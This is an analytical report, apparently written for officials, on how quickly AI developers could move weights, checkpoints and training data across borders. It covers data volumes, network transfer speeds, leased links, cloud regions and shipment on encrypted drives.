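After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. This stage uses different data: the tasks and their tests, the software in which the model carries them out, and logs of the attempts.

The logs of a model's attempts at training tasks grow fast, but a developer can continue training without them. At each training step, MiMo-V2.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 in all, which came to between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is 11 to 15 GB per step, or 11 to 15 TB over a thousand steps. Each step updates the model, and the next step mostly uses new attempts by the updated model. Old logs are still useful for studying what went wrong.

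The software takes up more space. A coding task needs a copy of the project to be repaired and the right versions of all the other programs it relies on. Developers package these as an image, a file from which they can start any number of identical, isolated test computers called sandboxes. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot used 51.2 million sandboxes to train and evaluate Kimi K3 but only 1.5 million images, an average of 34 sandboxes per image. Reuse can be much heavier. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Each run used between 24 and 88 images, which the machines kept on their local drives.

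An analyst should therefore count images rather than sandboxes. Their total size is hard to estimate because images share parts, such as the operating system, that a developer needs to store only once. If each of Moonshot's images added 1 GB of unique data, the collection would be 1.5 PB, and if each added 100 MB, it would be 150 TB. These averages are illustrative, since Moonshot's total is not public. Even at 1 GB per image, the images for each of Amazon's runs would total less than 0.1 TB.

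Developers can rebuild some images from short recipes that download public software, but others contain a lot of the developer's own work. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi built imitations of office software that run entirely on local files, removed traces of the solutions from the coding tasks, and repeatedly had an agent look for ways to cheat until it found none. Environments that run without outside services are easy to move because they work the same way in any data centre. Xiaomi also graded open-ended tasks with an earlier version of MiMo, and a developer who relied on such a grader would have to move its weights too.

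### Why a company's total holdings are a poor guide

The largest published figure for an AI company's data comes from OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, January 2026) put the company's data platform at more than 600 PB in 70,000 datasets. By May it held 1,500 PB in 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, the head of the platform.

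Most of the 1.5 exabytes is probably not training data. Xu and colleagues describe a platform on which employees look up user numbers, the effects of product launches and the state of the business. Researchers also use it, so it may hold some training data, but neither source gives the share. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 108 TB of text would be less than a hundredth of 1% of the total. An official who assumed that all 1.5 exabytes had to move would estimate nearly 30 years at 1 PB a week, although the files that matter could be moved in a day.

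ByteByteGo also reports that OpenAI moved 600 PB from one cloud provider to another in about two months because it was running out of capacity at the first. At that average speed, roughly 110 GB per second, 5 PB would take about 12 hours. According to ByteByteGo, the hard part was keeping tens of thousands of interdependent tables consistent while employees continued to use them, which isn't a problem for a fixed set of training files. The two providers may well have had data centres near each other, though, so the move is weak evidence of how fast data could cross a border.

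### What the project can leave behind

A developer who wants to continue an interrupted run needs only the data that the run has not yet read. Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens of training data, for example, take up 68 TB at 4 bytes per token and came in three parts, in the ratio 13:4:3. Once the run has read the first part, 24 TB remain, and after the second, 10 TB. Taking a little of the data already read would also be prudent, since developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable. The longest such return for the largest K2-Horizon model was 4,217 steps, which is about 0.14 trillion tokens, or 0.6 TB.

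Halfway through the same K2-Horizon run, the team replaced the data mix, discarded the optimizer state and continued from the weights alone. It raised the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, gradually over 1,000 steps and then trained for another 239,000. At the switch, the project needed about 1.5 TB of 32-bit weights and 32 TB of new data, compared with 60 TB of data for the whole run. This is a real example of a large run surviving the loss of its optimizer averages, as the optimizer arithmetic suggests is possible. The average prediction error rose from 0.88 just before the switch to 1.10 just after it, and was still 0.98 at the end of pre-training, but these figures are not directly comparable because the two halves used different data.

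Developers who change the data during a run may not have finished preparing it when the run starts. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research consortium, describes a first corpus with a target of about 20 trillion tokens and a second that the team improved while the model trained on the first. In a project like this, the later data could not have left the country months in advance, and an early order might arrive before that data exists.

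Public data doesn't need to cross the border from the original site, because the team abroad can download it from the publisher. About 70% of Motif 3's training data came from the Nemotron datasets that NVIDIA publishes. The remaining 30% is 3.75 trillion tokens, or 15 TB. K2-Horizon's web text came from sources such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and two other large web collections, and the university has published 21.6 TB of the data it prepared. A developer who downloads the original sources has to repeat the cleaning and selection, and raw web data is much larger than the cleaned text, so if the developer has already cleaned the data, copying the result is usually faster.

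Synthetic data, which other models write, is now a large part of many corpora. It accounts for about 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2-Horizon team trained on and more than 8 trillion of those prepared for Trinity Large. A developer could generate it again abroad with the same models and instructions, but this would be slow and the text would not be identical. Ten trillion tokens take up 40 TB, which can be copied in 40 hours at 1 TB an hour. To regenerate them in that time, the models would have to produce about 70 million tokens per second. Regeneration makes sense only for a developer who can't copy the data or has lost it.

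The greatest saving comes when a copy of the training data is already abroad, because the data then adds nothing to the copying time. Companies with data centres in several countries may keep the same dataset in more than one of them, and Dagher's account of American firms selling data to Chinese laboratories shows that some collections have several owners. An official who does not know where the copies are should assume that only the weights or the checkpoint still have to move.

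### Is training data petabyte-scale?

Whether a frontier model's training data amounts to petabytes, as people often say, depends mainly on what the model learns from. The table shows how much of each kind of material adds up to 1 PB, alongside the largest amounts from the projects above.

| Material | Assumed size | Amount in 1 PB | Largest amount above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes per token | 250 trillion tokens | 27 trillion (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) |
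| Sound | 64 kilobits per second | 35 million hours | 20 million hours (MiMo-V2.6) |
| Video | 5 megabits per second | 440,000 hours | 920,000 hours after filtering (Cosmos) |
| Software images | 1 GB each | 1 million images | 1.5 million (Kimi K3) |

For text, the claim is wrong by a wide margin unless it refers to the raw web pages. To reach 1 PB, a run would need about nine times as many tokens as MiMo-V2.6-Pro was trained on in its text stage. A closed developer might have used more tokens than the published counts, but good text is limited and synthetic text takes computation to produce.

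The claim holds for models that generate video and is plausible for models that learn from large numbers of images. The standard load of 5 PB belongs to this group and is close to the 4.8 PB that Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia on hard drives in 2025. Reinforcement learning data could also reach a petabyte if a developer keeps a million or more images that share few parts, but none of the projects here has published a total that confirms this.

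Most frontier models now accept images as well as text, so their training data can run to petabytes, but a project may not need all of it to continue. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was trained on 27 trillion tokens of text before its first 3 trillion tokens of mixed material, and a developer who moved a model like it could continue with text and add the images later. An official told that a dataset is too large to move quickly should ask the developer how much of it is still to be used in training, and how much of that is video.

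## Sending the files over a network

The table gives the minimum time to copy each of the four standard loads at three common link speeds, assuming that the link is the slowest stage and that the copy uses 80% of its capacity.

| Load | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 TB | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 15 TB | 4.2 hours | 25 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 150 TB | 42 hours | 4.2 hours | 1 hour |
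| 5 PB | 58 days | 5.8 days | 35 hours |

A company with a 100 Gb/s link could send the checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model abroad in less than half an hour. At 10 Gb/s, sending the released weights of a very large open model would take 25 minutes.

The 80% figure fits well-prepared copies, because the best ones on 100 Gb/s links have run at 72 to 92 Gb/s. Unprepared copies can be about ten times slower. The four supercomputing centres in the Petascale DTN project all had 100 Gb/s connections, yet copies between them rarely exceeded 10 Gb/s at first, according to *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (Zheng, Kordas and colleagues, 2025). The 10 Gb/s column is therefore a better guide to the likely result for a company that has never made a large copy over the route, even if the company's link is faster.

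### Distance

Most file copies use TCP, the protocol that makes sure data arrives complete. The sender keeps a copy of everything it has sent until the receiver confirms its arrival, so that it can send lost pieces again. The operating system limits how much unconfirmed data a connection can have outstanding, and this limit is called the window. When the window is full, the sender stops and waits. A confirmation takes one round trip to come back, so a connection can send at most one window per round trip:

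maximum throughput = window ÷ round-trip time

To keep a link busy, the window has to hold everything the link can carry during one round trip. Between Atlanta and Tokyo the round-trip time is about 150 milliseconds, so a 100 Gb/s link needs

100 Gb/s × 0.15 s = 15 Gb, or about 1.9 GB

of data in flight. Takahashi, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION*, note that Linux, the usual operating system on servers, allows only a few megabytes by default. A window of 4 MB is enough on a campus, where the round trip takes less than a millisecond and the formula gives more than 32 Gb/s. Across the Pacific, the same window limits a connection to 27 MB/s, or about 0.2 Gb/s. A 15 TB checkpoint would then take six and a half days on a link that could carry it in 25 minutes.

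An official shouldn't count on this delay, because the limit is a setting that can be raised. Takahashi and colleagues raised it to about 1 GB and divided each file among many connections, each with its own window. They also cite tests in which a single connection sustained 40 to 50 Gb/s at round-trip times of up to 104 milliseconds.

Lost data also slows transfers more as distance grows. TCP treats a loss as a sign of congestion, cuts its sending rate and builds it up again over many round trips. Fang, Stitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Systems Engineering Report*, argue that losses matter little on well-run backbone networks because they are rare there. They compared three versions of TCP's rule for adjusting its speed on a link between Switzerland and California. The standard Linux rule and a newer one from Google performed equally well, while one from the 1990s was slower. Losses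 are more common on the smaller networks between a building and the backbone.

In November 2024, Takahashi and colleagues sent a single 1 TB file from a server with ten flash drives at a supercomputing conference in Atlanta to a server in Tokyo, which wrote it to a fast flash storage system. The copy ran at 90 Gb/s over a 100 Gb/s link. They reported a time of about 95 seconds, although 1 TB takes 89 seconds at that rate. The result is close to a best case because it was the fastest of three runs, the design assumes a network without competing traffic, and encryption was off.

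### Storage speed

The same experiment also shows that copy speed can depend greatly on how incoming data is written to storage, even when the link, machines and file are the same. The transpacific copy reached only 12 Gb/s when the operating system collected the data in memory and wrote it to the drives in the background, as it normally does. It reached 36 Gb/s when the software wrote directly to storage one request at a time, and 90 Gb/s when the software issued many requests at once.

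In 2022, slow drives at the source limited the speed of a much larger copy. Lacinski, Liming and colleagues (2024), in *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation*, describe moving a climate data archive from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to laboratories in Illinois and Tennessee. All three sites had connections of 100 Gb/s or more, but the Californian storage could deliver only about 1.5 GB/s, roughly an eighth of what a 100 Gb/s link can carry.

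Reading the archive once at that speed takes 58 days, so the team read most of it only once and made the second copy from whichever laboratory already had the files, at up to 7.5 GB/s. Both copies were complete after 77 days. Maintenance shutdowns, unreadable files and a misconfigured file system at the source account for much of the time beyond the 58-day minimum.

The archive's 7.3 PB is in binary units, or 8.2 PB in the units used here. Each destination therefore received an average of about 1.2 GB/s (10 Gb/s). At that rate, the 5 PB multimodal dataset would take 47 days instead of the 5.8 days in the table.

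AI companies are likely to have faster storage for their checkpoints than the climate archive had for its files. A cluster that saves 15 TB every 90 seconds, as in the MLCommons example, writes at 167 GB/s, far more than a 100 Gb/s link can carry. Old training data is an exception, because companies often keep it on cheaper, slower drives.

Slow storage also doesn't guarantee a slow crossing. A developer can first copy some of the files to fast drives and send them from there while the slow storage supplies the rest. Fang and colleagues work out how much fast storage this takes. While a link carries the whole load at full speed, the slow storage delivers only a fraction of it, equal to its speed divided by the link's. Everything else has to be on the fast drives already:

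fast storage needed = load × (1 − storage speed ÷ link speed)

If storage reads at 1.5 GB/s and the link carries 10 GB/s, sending a 15 TB checkpoint at full link speed requires about 13 TB of it to be on fast drives beforehand. A single server of the type that Fang and colleagues tested holds 51 TB. The 5 PB dataset would need 4.25 PB of fast drives, or more than 80 such servers, so slow storage limits large datasets much more than checkpoints. Filling 13 TB of drives at 1.5 GB/s takes well over two hours, so a developer who starts only when an order is imminent saves no time overall. A developer who has already filled the drives needs only 25 minutes to send the checkpoint.

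### Many files, few files and checksums

How data is divided into files can change the transfer speed by more than a factor of 20. Zheng and colleagues measured this with Globus, which American laboratories use for most of their large copies. They sent 500 GB from Illinois to California at 2 Gb/s as a single file and at 46 Gb/s as 500 files of 1 GB each. Globus assigned each file to one process, so a single file left the other processes idle. When the researchers added a feature that splits a large file into chunks and sends them in parallel, the single file travelled 9.5 times as fast, and the advantage of using 500 files fell from a factor of 23 to 1.9.

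Very small files also slow a transfer, because the software has to open, record and close each one. For files of a few kilobytes, this takes longer than moving the contents. In a storage test by Fang and colleagues, throughput was close to zero for the smallest files and levelled off near 455 Gb/s for large ones. The climate archive had 29 million files, and one attempt to list a very large directory used up a computer's memory. Weights and checkpoints consist of large files, which can be copied quickly. A collection of images may consist of hundreds of millions of small files, unless the developer has already packed them into larger archives for training.

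Checking the copy for errors also takes time. As the software reads each file at the source, it calculates a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. After the receiving machine writes the file, it reads it back and recalculates the checksum. If the two checksums differ, the software has to send the file again.

Zheng and colleagues report an experiment that moved a petabyte over a 100 Gb/s network between two sites in Illinois. The transfer took 24 hours without checksums, at an average of 92 Gb/s, and almost 31 hours with them, at 72 Gb/s, so checksums added more than a quarter to the copying time. They describe the load as 2^50 bytes, but their average rates fit 10^15 bytes, and the link could not have carried the larger amount in a day.

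Developers have a good reason to accept the delay from checking copied files. In four years of Globus records, one check failed for every 1.26 TB on average, although some failures occurred because people changed files during the copy. At that rate, a 15 TB checkpoint would have about 12 failures and a 5 PB dataset about 4,000.

### Encryption and shared links

Encryption used to slow fast copies considerably, but current processors have built-in instructions for it. In September 2025, Fang and colleagues tested encrypted copies between Switzerland and California on a 100 Gb/s production link that also carried a pharmaceutical company's other traffic. The round-trip time was about 150 milliseconds, the same as between Atlanta and Tokyo. Two servers with mid-range processors sustained about 84 Gb/s, though small files transferred more slowly.

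Fang works for Zettar, the company that sells the copying software, and the files went from one set of fast drives to another rather than between the company's main storage systems. Two other tests of the same software support the result. In May 2026, an engineer from the computer maker HPE reached more than 80 Gb/s between the American Midwest and Central Europe on the first attempt, also with servers Zettar had configured. According to Takahashi and colleagues, ESnet used this software in 2020 to move 1 PB between drives on a 100 Gb/s test network with a round-trip time of about 90 milliseconds. The transfer took 28 hours 45 minutes, averaging 77 Gb/s, and the storage could deliver only 83 Gb/s.

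The company's own network can slow a transfer more than the long-distance link. Fang and colleagues describe transfers of a 1.2 TiB (1.3 TB) set of microscope images from a Japanese laboratory to Amazon's cloud in Virginia. The laboratory had a 10 Gb/s network and a firewall that slowed the traffic. Zettar's software took 40 minutes, or about 4.4 Gb/s, while Amazon's standard command-line tool took almost four hours, or 0.75 Gb/s.

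The network can also send files along a path much slower than the connections at either end. The *WLCG Mini-Capability Challenge* (2026) tested the computing sites that process data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. An American site and one in Prague, both with 400 Gb/s connections, copied test data across the Atlantic. Equipment run by ESnet, a US research network, sent all the traffic along the shortest path, which was a single 100 Gb/s link, until the researchers reported the problem and ESnet fixed it.

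### Links of 400 Gb/s

The 400 Gb/s column of the table is more theoretical than the others. Arora, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking XRootD-HTTPS on 400Gbps Links with Variable Latencies*, tested two identical servers, each with 64 processor cores and a 400 Gb/s network card. The servers sat side by side in San Diego, connected through loops across a research network that gave real round-trip times of 5 to 120 milliseconds. One server could not exceed about 260 Gb/s, however many connections were open, even with almost no network distance between the machines.

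Longer distances needed more computing power. Reaching 100 Gb/s over the longest loops took 64 cores and four copies of the transfer program running at once. A test aiming for 200 Gb/s fell short on a path with exactly 200 Gb/s of reserved capacity, but the same machines reached that speed when 400 Gb/s was reserved. Transfers can apparently slow down before a link is full, which is another reason not to assume they will use all of its capacity.

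Fang and colleagues object that these figures don't measure real copies, because the test files were in memory, not on drives. The objection is fair, but it makes the result more useful as an upper limit, because a server that can't exceed 260 Gb/s from memory won't do so from drives with the same software. A company that wants to use 80% of a 400 Gb/s link, or 320 Gb/s, would therefore need at least two such servers at each end and storage fast enough to supply them. That is a small obstacle for a company with thousands of servers, but it takes more preparation than a copy at 100 Gb/s.

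The next table applies the measured speeds to two of the standard loads.

| Measured copy | Speed | 15 TB | 5 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta to Tokyo, one file, no encryption | 90 Gb/s | 22 minutes | 5 days |
| Switzerland to California, encrypted, shared link | 84 Gb/s | 24 minutes | 5.5 days |
| 1 PB within Illinois, with checksums | 72 Gb/s | 28 minutes | 6.4 days |
| Petascale DTN centres, after improvements | 23 to 57 Gb/s | 35 to 89 minutes | 8 to 20 days |
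| Petascale DTN centres, before improvements | 6 to 13 Gb/s | 2.5 to 5.6 hours | 5 to 11 weeks |
| Climate archive, average over 77 days | 10 Gb/s | 3.4 hours | 47 days |
| Japan to Virginia, standard cloud tool | 0.75 Gb/s | 45 hours | 20 months |

The Petascale DTN project is the best evidence of how much preparation can speed up transfers. The project tested transfers with 4.4 TB of simulation results in 19,260 files. Across the twelve routes between the four centres, the average speed rose from 9 to 40 Gb/s, and even the slowest route ended well above the goal of 1 PB a week. The improvements came from better servers, network upgrades, new software settings and continued monitoring, all of which a large AI company could also arrange. Most of these centres' staff already specialized in moving large files, so an ordinary company might start from a lower speed.

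Even a slow copy of weights or checkpoints would be fast enough to matter. At the slowest speed in the table, a 15 TB checkpoint takes less than two days. Transfer speed determines whether an order could arrive in time only for datasets of hundreds of terabytes or more.

### Leasing a new link

A company that needs more international capacity usually leases a wavelength, a colour of light reserved for its data in a shared optical fibre. The usual speeds are 10, 100 and 400 Gb/s.

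TeleGeography, a telecommunications market research firm, reports in *The State of the Network* (2026) that the median price of 100 Gb/s between Africa and Europe was $32,272 a month in late 2024, 5.9 times the price from London to New York. The London to New York price was therefore about $5,500 a month. Prices on that route have fallen by only about 2% a year, according to Parker (2025), in *European Bandwidth Market*. The table uses the $5,500 figure, Parker's price for Frankfurt to London, and the price ratios between routes in TeleGeography (2025). The ratios between 400 and 100 Gb/s prices come from Schult (2026), in *400G*.

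| Route | 100 Gb/s, per month | 400 Gb/s, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt to London | $1,150 | about $3,000 |
| London to New York | about $5,500 | about $21,000 |
| Los Angeles to Tokyo | about $15,000 | about $60,000 |
| Marseille to Singapore | about $25,000 | no figure |

These prices are medians from late 2024 to late 2025 and exclude installation and the local connections at each end. Lightyear, which collects price quotes from network providers, gives a 2026 median of $2,050 a month for a 100 Gb/s connection within the United States, about one and a half times the $1,385 median for 10 Gb/s.

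A company that trains frontier models can afford the bandwidth. At 80% use, a 100 Gb/s link can carry 26 PB in a month, so the London to New York price is about 21 cents per terabyte. Sending the 5 PB dataset would take less than a week. An ordinary internet connection costs no more. TeleGeography puts the lowest prices in the most competitive cities at 5 cents a month for each megabit per second, or $5,000 a month for 100 Gb/s.

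Setting up the connection takes far longer than copying the files. The carrier has to reserve capacity on each part of the route, and technicians have to connect the equipment at both ends. One to three months is a reasonable rule of thumb when the fibre already reaches both buildings, but it is not a measured average, so an official should ask the carrier about the particular route. It can take much longer if someone has to lay new fibre to a building.

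A 15 TB checkpoint that takes 25 minutes to send over an existing link could therefore take two months if the company has to order the link first. How fast a company could move the files after hearing about a government order depends more on the network contracts it has already signed than on anything it could buy afterwards.

### Cloud connections and private networks

Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider can connect their own data centre directly to the provider's network. Fang and colleagues report that Google sells such connections at 10 and 100 Gb/s, Microsoft at up to 100 Gb/s and Amazon at up to 400 Gb/s. The customer needs a physical link to one of the provider's sites, but a company already in the same building as the provider needs only a cable between two rooms.

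Providers generally charge for the connection by the hour and for the data by the gigabyte. Rates vary by provider, region and contract, and large customers negotiate discounts. At an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte, sending a 15 TB checkpoint would cost $300 and the 5 PB dataset $100,000.

A company that already trains in the cloud may not need to order a link. The large providers have data centres in many countries and connect them with their own networks, so a customer can rent storage in another region and copy the files there. The customer doesn't control the provider's network, and each rented machine may be slow. In 2019, Fang and colleagues got at most about 6 Gb/s from Amazon machines with 10 Gb/s connections. But copies can run in parallel, and 14 such machines would together reach about 84 Gb/s if the storage and the provider's network kept up. A customer that rents thousands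 of machines for training can easily spare 14. The deciding factor is therefore whether the customer already has an account and storage quota in the foreign region. If it doesn't, it can often arrange them much faster than a new fibre link.

The largest technology companies own much of the capacity. TeleGeography reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and other content and cloud companies accounted for almost three-quarters of all international bandwidth in use in 2024, and for at least 80% across the Atlantic and the Pacific. They are still adding capacity, and Meta plans a cable between the United States and France that would carry a petabit per second, according to DCD's *Meta plans Petal, the first transoceanic subsea cable at petabit capacity*. TeleGeography's *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* says companies are acquiring unused fibre and extra routes now because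 nobody knows how much bandwidth AI will need.

The price of a link and the time needed to order one don't limit copying for these companies. The link speeds in the first table may not apply to them, because they can combine many wavelengths between their own data centres. Copying speed then depends on storage and on how many servers take part. An AI developer without its own network can also benefit if it trains in the data centres of a company that has one.

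### Routes from the United States

Europe is the easiest destination. Schult reports that 400 Gb/s service now makes up a sizable part of the sales carriers are negotiating within the United States, within Europe and across the Atlantic. Telecompaper's *AT&T Express Waves expands 400G wavelength service in US metro markets* says AT&T sells it in more than 40 American metropolitan areas. EXA Infrastructure's *Looking at Europe?*, a carrier's sales page, lists eight transatlantic cable systems on which customers can lease 100 or 400 Gb/s.

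New capacity across the Atlantic is nevertheless becoming scarce. Parker reports that content and cloud companies use 93% of it and that little of their share reaches the open market. Blackman (2026, *Atlantic crossing*) reports that seven of the 21 Atlantic cables are close to retirement and that capacity for lease could run short as early as 2027. By October 2026, EXA was warning that capacity was running out much earlier than forecast (Blackman, 2026, *This is the crunch*). EXA is responding with a new 500 Tb/s cable, due to open at the end of 2029 (Telecompaper, *Exa announces new transatlantic cable between New Jersey, Somerset*).

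The shortage could make a new lease take longer to get and more expensive, but it would hardly affect a company that already has one. A 100 Gb/s wavelength is about 1/5,000 of the planned cable's capacity.

Data for the Gulf states usually crosses the Atlantic and Europe, then the Mediterranean and the Red Sea, which is the weakest part of the route. TeleGeography reports that competing Yemeni authorities and attacks on ships have delayed both new cables and repairs. After three cables failed off Yemen in February 2024, repairs could not begin for five months. Several planned cables, including a long section of the very large 2Africa system, have yet to be laid in these waters. Carriers are building land routes across Saudi Arabia to the Emirates and Oman to avoid the area.

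These figures don't include a published median price for leasing a wavelength from the United States to the Gulf. The nearest comparison is Marseille to Singapore, which also relies on the Red Sea and costs about $25,000 a month, 4.5 times as much as London to New York. A company would probably pay for the Atlantic crossing as well. The combined cost would still be small for an AI developer, so whether capacity is available matters more than its price. A developer whose cloud provider already has a data centre in the Gulf would use the provider's connection instead.

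Data can cross the Pacific to Southeast Asia through Japan or on newer direct cables. Carriers sell fewer 400 Gb/s wavelengths across the Pacific than across the Atlantic. In Schult's figures, 400 Gb/s from Los Angeles to Tokyo costs 3.9 times as much as 100 Gb/s, so there is almost no discount per unit of capacity. Capacity is growing, and TeleGeography expects companies to spend more than $3 billion on new Pacific cables between 2025 and 2027, the most of any route. American opposition to direct cables to China has encouraged several projects that link the United States to Southeast Asia instead, including Echo and Bifrost. Delays are common in the South China Sea, where Chinese permits are hard to obtain, and the SJC-2 cable there opened in July 2025, almost five years late.

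A route can have enough capacity without a particular company being able to use it. Fang and colleagues point out that Chinese engineers flew data to Malaysia on hard drives after months of preparation, although a 100 Gb/s link could have moved it in less than a week. They blame inefficient methods of electronic transfer. It is at least as likely that the company had no link of that size between the two sites, in which case carrying drives was a reasonable alternative.

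## Carrying the files on encrypted drives

A company without a fast link to the destination can send the files by plane on encrypted drives. Machines at the origin encrypt the files and write them to the drives. Someone packs the drives, either flies with them or hands them to a freight company, and clears customs. At the destination, machines copy the files into storage, and software checks the copies for errors.

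Packing, flying and clearing customs take about as long for 1 TB as for 1 PB. Writing, reading and checking the data take longer as the load grows, but a company can shorten these steps by using more drives. Carrying drives is therefore slow for small loads but competitive for very large ones.

### How long the drives take to fill

One drive is slow, but a company can write to dozens or hundreds at once. If the source storage can supply them all, a hundred drives take no longer to fill than one. The writing time depends on how much data each drive receives:

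writing time = (load ÷ number of drives) ÷ writing speed of one drive

The largest hard drives in use hold 44 TB. Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping them in volume, though only to two large cloud providers. WD began shipping a 40 TB model in August, according to StorageReview. Other buyers may have to settle for smaller drives. Most of Seagate's supply is sold out through 2028, according to Shilov's *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (2026).

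Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* gives the 44 TB drive's speed as around 300 MB/s but calls the figure speculation. It is plausible, because a Seagate data sheet lists 240 to 285 MB/s for other recent drives. These are maximum speeds, which a drive reaches only at the outer edge of its disks, because the disks turn at a constant rate and the longer outer tracks hold more data. Near the centre the speed falls to about half. The average over the whole drive is about 225 MB/s, so filling 44 TB takes about 54 hours.

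Solid-state drives store data in flash memory and have no moving parts. The largest on sale hold 245 TB, and *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined* (Downing, 2026) lists 512 TB models planned for 2027. StorageReview's *245TB KIOXIA LC9 SSD Sets New SSD Density Record* reports that Kioxia's 245 TB drive writes at up to 3 GB/s and reads at up to 12 GB/s. The technology news site HotHardware gives nearly the same speeds for Micron's 245 TB drive. At these speeds, filling a drive takes about 23 hours and reading it back takes less than six.

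Magnetic tape is still common for long-term storage. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps some of its nuclear weapons data on tapes in a robotic library. The newest standard format, LTO-10, holds 30 TB per cartridge, according to TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem*. The article also gives a compressed capacity of 75 TB, but that assumes the data shrinks to two-fifths of its size, and weights and compressed video will not. A tape drive writes at about 400 MB/s, so a cartridge takes about 21 hours to fill.

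| Medium | Capacity | Time to fill one | Weight of one | Needed for 5 PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | 44 TB | 54 hours | 0.7 kg | 114 drives, 80 kg |
| Solid-state drive | 245 TB | 23 hours | 0.2 kg | 21 drives, 4 kg |
| LTO-10 tape | 30 TB | 21 hours | 0.2 kg | 167 cartridges, 33 kg |

The weights are typical for each type of storage medium and exclude packing. Even the heaviest option is a small air-freight shipment, so neither weight nor volume would stop a company from flying a 5 PB dataset abroad.

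Unlike hard drives, tape cartridges need a separate tape drive to read and write them, which costs thousands of dollars. A company with ten tape drives could write only 4 GB/s however many cartridges it bought, so writing 5 PB would take two weeks. The destination also needs compatible tape drives. TechRadar suggests that this is why the Chinese engineers who flew data to Malaysia in 2025 did not use tape.

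The next table applies the formula to the standard loads, using the fewest drives that hold each one.

| Load | Hard drives | Writing time | Solid-state drives | Writing time | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 TB | 1 | 1.9 hours | 1 | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 15 TB | 1 | 19 hours | 1 | 1.4 hours | 21 minutes |
| 150 TB | 4 | 46 hours | 1 | 14 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 5 PB | 114 | 54 hours | 21 | 22 hours | 5.5 hours |

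Hard drives read at about the same speed as they write, so the hard-drive writing times also apply to reading the files at the destination. A partly filled hard drive finishes somewhat sooner than the table suggests, because drives normally fill their fast outer tracks first.

Using more drives than necessary saves time. Writing a 15 TB checkpoint to ten solid-state drives could take eight minutes, instead of 1.4 hours with one drive, if the source storage can deliver 30 GB/s. The source is more likely to limit the speed for the 5 PB dataset. Writing to 21 solid-state drives at full speed requires 63 GB/s, and if the source delivers only 10 GB/s, writing the dataset takes almost six days on any kind of drive.

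Larger drives will not necessarily make the copy faster. *Gigantic DapuStor R6060 512TB E2 NVMe SSD Shown at FMS 2026* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a drive with twice the capacity of Kioxia's. Ten of these would hold the 5 PB dataset, but if they also wrote at 3 GB/s, filling them would take almost two days instead of one.

### Errors on arrival

Some data may be unreadable on arrival. Seagate's data sheet for its 36 TB drive allows for one unreadable sector, a small block of data, in every 10^15 bits read. A 15 TB checkpoint is 1.2 × 10^14 bits, so at that rate about one trip in eight would have such an error. The 5 PB dataset is 4 × 10^16 bits, so about 40 unreadable sectors are likely. Drives can also fail outright after rough handling.

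Storage systems usually protect against data loss by writing redundant data to extra drives, so they can reconstruct whatever is missing. Two extra drives for every ten would raise the number of hard drives for 5 PB from 114 to about 137. The company could also keep the originals and send replacements for damaged files over an ordinary internet connection, since the missing pieces would be small. If customs keeps a drive, the company can recover its contents only if the redundant data covers the loss or the original files are still accessible.

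### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a secret number called a key. According to Kioxia's announcement, reposted by CDRinfo, the company's 245 TB drive uses AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. There are about 10^77 possible keys, too many to try them all. The US National Security Agency includes AES-256 in CNSA 2.0, its list of algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers.

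Some drives encrypt everything they write in their own circuitry, with almost no loss of speed. TechRadar's *Kioxia unveils 246TB SSD behemoth* lists such versions of Kioxia's drive. The drive stores the encryption key but does not use it until someone supplies the owner's unlocking key. A server can instead encrypt the files before writing them, so the drives never hold the encryption key. This is also fast because current processors have built-in encryption instructions.

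Encryption protects the files from being read if a drive is lost, stolen or seized. It does not hide the drives, their number or their capacity, or protect the files at either end, where machines have to decrypt them for use. It also can't prevent the loss of the data. An official can stop the move by holding the only copy of an encrypted dataset, even without being able to read it, but holding one of several copies may achieve very little.

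A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so it doesn't have to travel with the drives. The developer can send it over any secure connection after the drives arrive, or the team at the destination may already have it. Companies have an ordinary reason to keep the key separate, since a thief who steals the drives can't read the data. The courier may therefore be unable to unlock the drives for an official, who would have to ask the people who control the key what the drives contain.

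Drives that have crossed a border are unusable until the key arrives, but sending it takes less than a second, so the key adds negligible time to an estimate. An order could require the developer to destroy the key, which would make every copy encrypted with it useless, but only if nobody had kept another copy of the key. Proving that no other copy existed would be as hard for the developer as proving that it had deleted the files.

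### Appliances from cloud companies

Cloud companies also lend customers rugged boxes of drives, which customers fill and send back for the company to load into its cloud. These transfer appliances were a popular way to move large archives before fast links became common, but they are becoming harder to get. In 2024 Amazon retired Snowmobile, a shipping container on a truck that could hold 100 PB. In November 2025 it stopped offering the smaller Snowball, which holds up to 210 TB, to new customers. It now directs them to copy files over the network or to upload from their own drives at sites in a few cities. Microsoft's Data Box came in versions of 120 TB and 525 TB in 2025, and Google's Transfer Appliance held up to 300 TB.

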